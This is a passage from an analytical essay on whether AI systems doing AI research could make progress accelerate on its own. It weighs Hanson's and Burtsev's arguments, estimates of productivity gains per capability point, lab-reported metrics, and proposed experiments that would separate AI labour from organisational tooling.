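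In a conversation summarized by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson compared advances in AI to innovations by firms. He said Google's software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but not in all others, because an innovation rarely applies far beyond the field that produced it. He also expects growth to cause problems, and in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, he writes that a superintelligent system would have to be "extremely capable at managing its now-enormous internal coordination problems". The post interprets this as a comparison with large firms.

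The passage is too brief to be strong evidence by itself. One reader commented that the works Hanson cites support a weaker claim than he makes, and Muehlhauser agreed. Some of the passage is also out of date. Hanson wrote in 2016 that proposals for new AI architectures were becoming rarer, but researchers at Google introduced the Transformer a year later.

His claim that algorithms improve because hardware does has held up better. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and co-authors in which training methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. They also describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed, better algorithms help only until A reaches T, when capability peaks at T². If anything like this is true, progress made while hardware was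 growing rapidly overstates what AI systems doing research could achieve on a fixed stock of chips, however well they were organized.

Having many small details to master is not much of an obstacle if the details are in software, because a lab's AI systems can use all of that software from the start. AI systems may even be well suited to making small, independent improvements. Stockfish's developers try many patches to find a few good ones, and a large AI workforce could run that kind of search in many places at once. But the developers could do this only because Fishtest separated the good patches from the bad, so the question is again whether AI systems can build and maintain such testing systems for problems less clearly defined than chess.

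Hanson's argument is also about one small project against the world, so it does not rule out acceleration across many labs that learn from one another. Burtsev extends his own model of self-improvement to this case. Suppose two identical labs each have a ratio of boost to difficulty of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. Each lab's gains would die out if it worked alone, because its ratio would be below 1, but with both labs the ratio is 1.1 and the gains compound.

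If innovation is distributed in this way, H belongs partly to the whole field, and an estimate of r from one lab's staff and budget would miss part of the feedback. A lab that hid its results to protect its lead would weaken this feedback for its rivals and, after a delay, for itself.

### Whether human returns predict AI returns

Chollet and Hanson were writing about possible futures, long before AI systems did useful research. In January 2026, the LessWrong post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* discussed what could be learned from the record so far. A commenter replied that the record of human research is useless for answering the most important question.

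The commenter's reason is that runaway progress probably depends on some mental input that AI systems can increase but people hardly can. This input might be the ability to reach a good design from very few experiments, to train oneself in skills that become useful only a million steps later, or to develop in a few years theories that would have taken people a thousand. We can learn nothing about such an input by watching human researchers, just as no one could have learned how fast COVID-19 would spread by studying the years before it existed.

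The data cannot reveal the effect of a missing input that stayed constant while people did the research. In the Jones law, if that input is Z with exponent ζ, then Z^ζ is part of the constant θ, and the fitted λ and β are the same whatever the value of ζ. Longer or better data of the same kind would not change this. Organizational capability, by contrast, grew during the sample and so distorted the estimate.

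The author conceded that AI research may look nothing like human research late in the process. Early on, AI systems will probably work much like a large human workforce, especially while people manage them. If the returns to human research are too low for acceleration, the first stage is less likely to start. The commenter replied that a failure to start shows only that current capability is not enough, and the next level might be enough.

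The author's argument seems stronger for the opening stage. The historical estimate applies best when AI systems do the same tasks in the same organization, which is roughly the situation while people still manage the work. The commenter's input may exist, but nobody has proposed a value for its exponent. Because no failed start refutes the commenter's claim, evidence can weaken it only slowly, as the commenter admits.

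The post's list of useful evidence shows how easily organization can be mistaken for talent. Its author would count labs continuing to make up for less computing power with better people, as Anthropic did in recent years, as medium-strength evidence for high returns to labor. Discoveries by universities with few chips, or by Chinese labs under export restrictions, would suggest that research needs little computing power. Both comparisons separate computing power from everything else, but they don't separate talent from organization. A lab that gets more from fewer chips may have better researchers, better tools or better managers, and only the gain from better researchers would support a high return to adding AI labor.

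### The gain in research for each point of AI capability

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to count AI researchers at all. Their threshold, a 15 percent gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, comes from a condition for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The condition is a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point) × (points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

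They estimate that the return to research is 1. They set the last number to 6.5, the slope of a line relating models' index scores to the logarithm of training compute. This assumes that a gain in efficiency improves a model as much as the same gain in compute would, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or 4.5 points. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

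The current figure of 9 percent is ln 4 divided by the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. The 4 is the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, and the calculation assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. With this figure, the product of the three numbers is 0.56. Doubling efficiency would therefore produce AI systems that speed up research enough for about half of another doubling, and the effect would shrink with each round.

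The result depends heavily on the reported gain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4- to 2-fold. The table shows what each figure would imply if it applied to the same 16 points.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 |
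| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 15% | 1.00 |

Even the fourfold figure probably overstates the effect on research as a whole, because it covers only the tasks that people do, and research also needs computing power. If labor has a third of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labor raises research effort by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

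However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If engineers gained nothing from the first seven points and the whole fourfold increase came with the last nine, the recent gain per point would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Periodic surveys using the same questions would show how quickly the gain per point is rising, but they would not correct for respondents' optimism.

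The gain can also be estimated from spending. If one more point of capability is worth as much as increasing the number of AI researchers by a fraction γ, and running them takes a share S of research spending, the gain per point is γS. Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from an older study of how developers can trade training compute against the compute used to run a model. To reach the threshold, S would have to exceed 51 percent at the higher γ, and even 100 percent would be too low at the lower one. No lab publishes S. At OpenAI, coding assistants' share of research compute reportedly grew 100-fold in six months, so it was at most 1 percent at the start of that period.

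The return of 1 is calculated from growth in staff and computing power, so it leaves out growth in organizational capability, H, just as a headcount does. If better organization had added 0.1 a year to research effort, the return would be 0.92 and the threshold would rise from 15 to about 17 percent.

The reported productivity gain has the opposite omission. Anthropic's engineers used Claude in a lab that people had built, where people chose the problems and reviewed the results. Between early 2025 and the survey, the lab presumably also improved the software through which its engineers use Claude. If part of the fourfold gain came from those improvements and would have happened with the old models too, the 9 percent figure is too high. If better models wrote the improvements, that part of the gain belongs in the feedback loop. We can't separate these cases using the survey, which also gives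 no estimate for a lab without the engineers.

### What the labs' internal measures record

Anthropic and OpenAI have published other signs that AI is speeding up their research, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them. The largest figure comes from Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, who report that each engineer there merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

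Merged code measures activity, much like the number of tests in Stockfish. A lab has to review and test code before merging it. A lab with fast automatic tests will merge more of what the same AI system writes than a lab where an engineer reads every line, and a lab that relaxes its standards will merge more still. The count therefore depends on both the AI system and the review process. It also rises much more than the fourfold productivity gain engineers report, although the two figures cover different periods.

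Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 percent of the time, up from half the time for models released in 2025. This is the best evidence here against the view that judgment will stay with people. But the win rate measures only how well a model chooses in a single case. Judgment in an organization also requires someone to notice that a decision is needed, put the relevant facts together and have the authority to act on the answer.

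Tests of autonomous work leave out most of the organization. Recent documentation for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 shows that AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimization problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. In such tests, somebody else has already defined the task and decided how to score the answer. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that these problems resemble real work on training language models. They expect larger gains where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, than where it takes many, such as developing a new architecture.

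Studies outside the labs are mixed too. Si and co-authors found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Trehan and Chopra reported weaknesses in both taste and execution across four attempts at autonomous research. Good ideas on paper are evidently not enough, but four attempts cannot show whether the same AI systems would have done better in a better organization.

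Burtsev's model has a term for what all these measures leave out. He calls it operational closure, the fraction χ of a potential gain that survives evaluation, integration and deployment and so reaches the next generation of AI systems. With a for the potential gain and σ for the rate at which research gets harder, improvements compound when

χa/σ > 1

Suppose two labs use the same AI system and a/σ is 1.5 at both. A lab that realizes 60 percent of the potential gain has a ratio of 0.9, and one that realizes 80 percent has a ratio of 1.2. Progress is then self-reinforcing only at the second lab, where the ratio is above 1, and the difference is due entirely to how the labs are organized.

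Burtsev stresses that high closure does not require removing people. A lab whose staff check and adopt AI-written improvements efficiently can have higher closure than a fully automated lab whose results often fail evaluation. But χ can fall as the volume of work grows, because reviewers and secure machines for running experiments are limited. A value of χ measured while AI produces a tenth of a lab's research may not hold when AI produces nearly all of it.

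### Separating AI labor from the organization

All the figures so far come from AI systems working in organizations that improved at the same time, or from tests with hardly any organization around the systems. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill conclude that targeted experiments are the best way forward. Experiments on organizations are easier when AI systems do the research, because a lab can start identical copies of a system as often as it can afford and give them different tools each time, which a company cannot do with human staff.

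The simplest design varies the workforce and the tools independently. A lab would give teams of AI agents the same research problem and computing power, but each team would have either 100 or 200 agents and either today's tools or those of three years ago. The table gives invented results, with each team's rate of progress shown relative to that of the 100-agent team with the old tools.

| | Tools of three years ago | Today's tools |
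|---|---|---|
| 100 agents | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 200 agents | 1.50 | 2.25 |

Doubling the workforce multiplies progress by 1.5, so λ is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58. Three years of better tools also multiply progress by 1.5, which adds (ln 1.5)/3, or 0.135, a year. Dividing by λ gives the equivalent staff growth, 0.23 a year. Adding that to headcount growth of 0.86 a year would lower the estimated returns from 1.07 to 0.84.

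If the larger team with today's tools did better than 2.25, that would mean better tools raise λ itself, perhaps by helping agents avoid duplicating one another's work. It would then be wrong to assume that λ stays constant as a lab grows.

One weakness of this design is that it measures the tools' effect on AI agents, while the correction to the historical estimate depends on their effect on people. Agents may gain little from a convenient display of results but a lot from fast automatic tests. Testing old and new tools with human researchers, as proposed earlier, would show whether the two effects are similar. Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomized trial of AI capability, in which some teams get a newer model and others keep the old one. Running that trial with two sets of tools would show how much of the gain per point depends on the lab around the model.

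Placing the same agents in different labs would test how the labs allocate chips and approve experiments, as well as their software. Two labs could each try both labs' models. If both models do better in the same lab, that lab has the better organization. If each does better in its own lab, the advantage comes from the fit between model and lab, much like the bond between long-standing co-inventors, and would not carry over to another institution. Competing labs are unlikely to share their code, but an outside evaluator with access to both could run the comparison, or one lab could compare its internal tools with open-source ones.

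A single lab could test how authority over experiments affects research by requiring some teams of agents to get a human manager's approval for each large experiment, while letting others spend a fixed budget as they choose. Comparing the teams' results would show how much the lab's performance depends on human decisions, and whether the approvals improve the choice of experiments enough to justify the wait.

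Research results vary a lot from one attempt to the next, so any of these trials would need many repetitions. If the logarithm of progress had a standard deviation of 0.5 between attempts, detecting a 20 percent difference with the usual 80 percent reliability would take about 120 attempts per condition. That is affordable for small training problems but not for experiments near the size of a lab's largest models, where accumulated judgment may matter most.

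These comparisons measure the value of an organization that already exists. To learn whether AI systems can make an organization grow, a lab could give agents an empty code repository, fixed computing power and a series of research problems, and record how their pace changes as they build their own tools. The agents would have an advantage over the lab's founders because they would have seen a great deal of open-source code in training, so the most informative results would come after they had caught up with the lab's existing tools. If their pace then leveled off, the AI workforce would have reproduced the organization without continuing its growth, and the return to use in a forecast would be λ/β.
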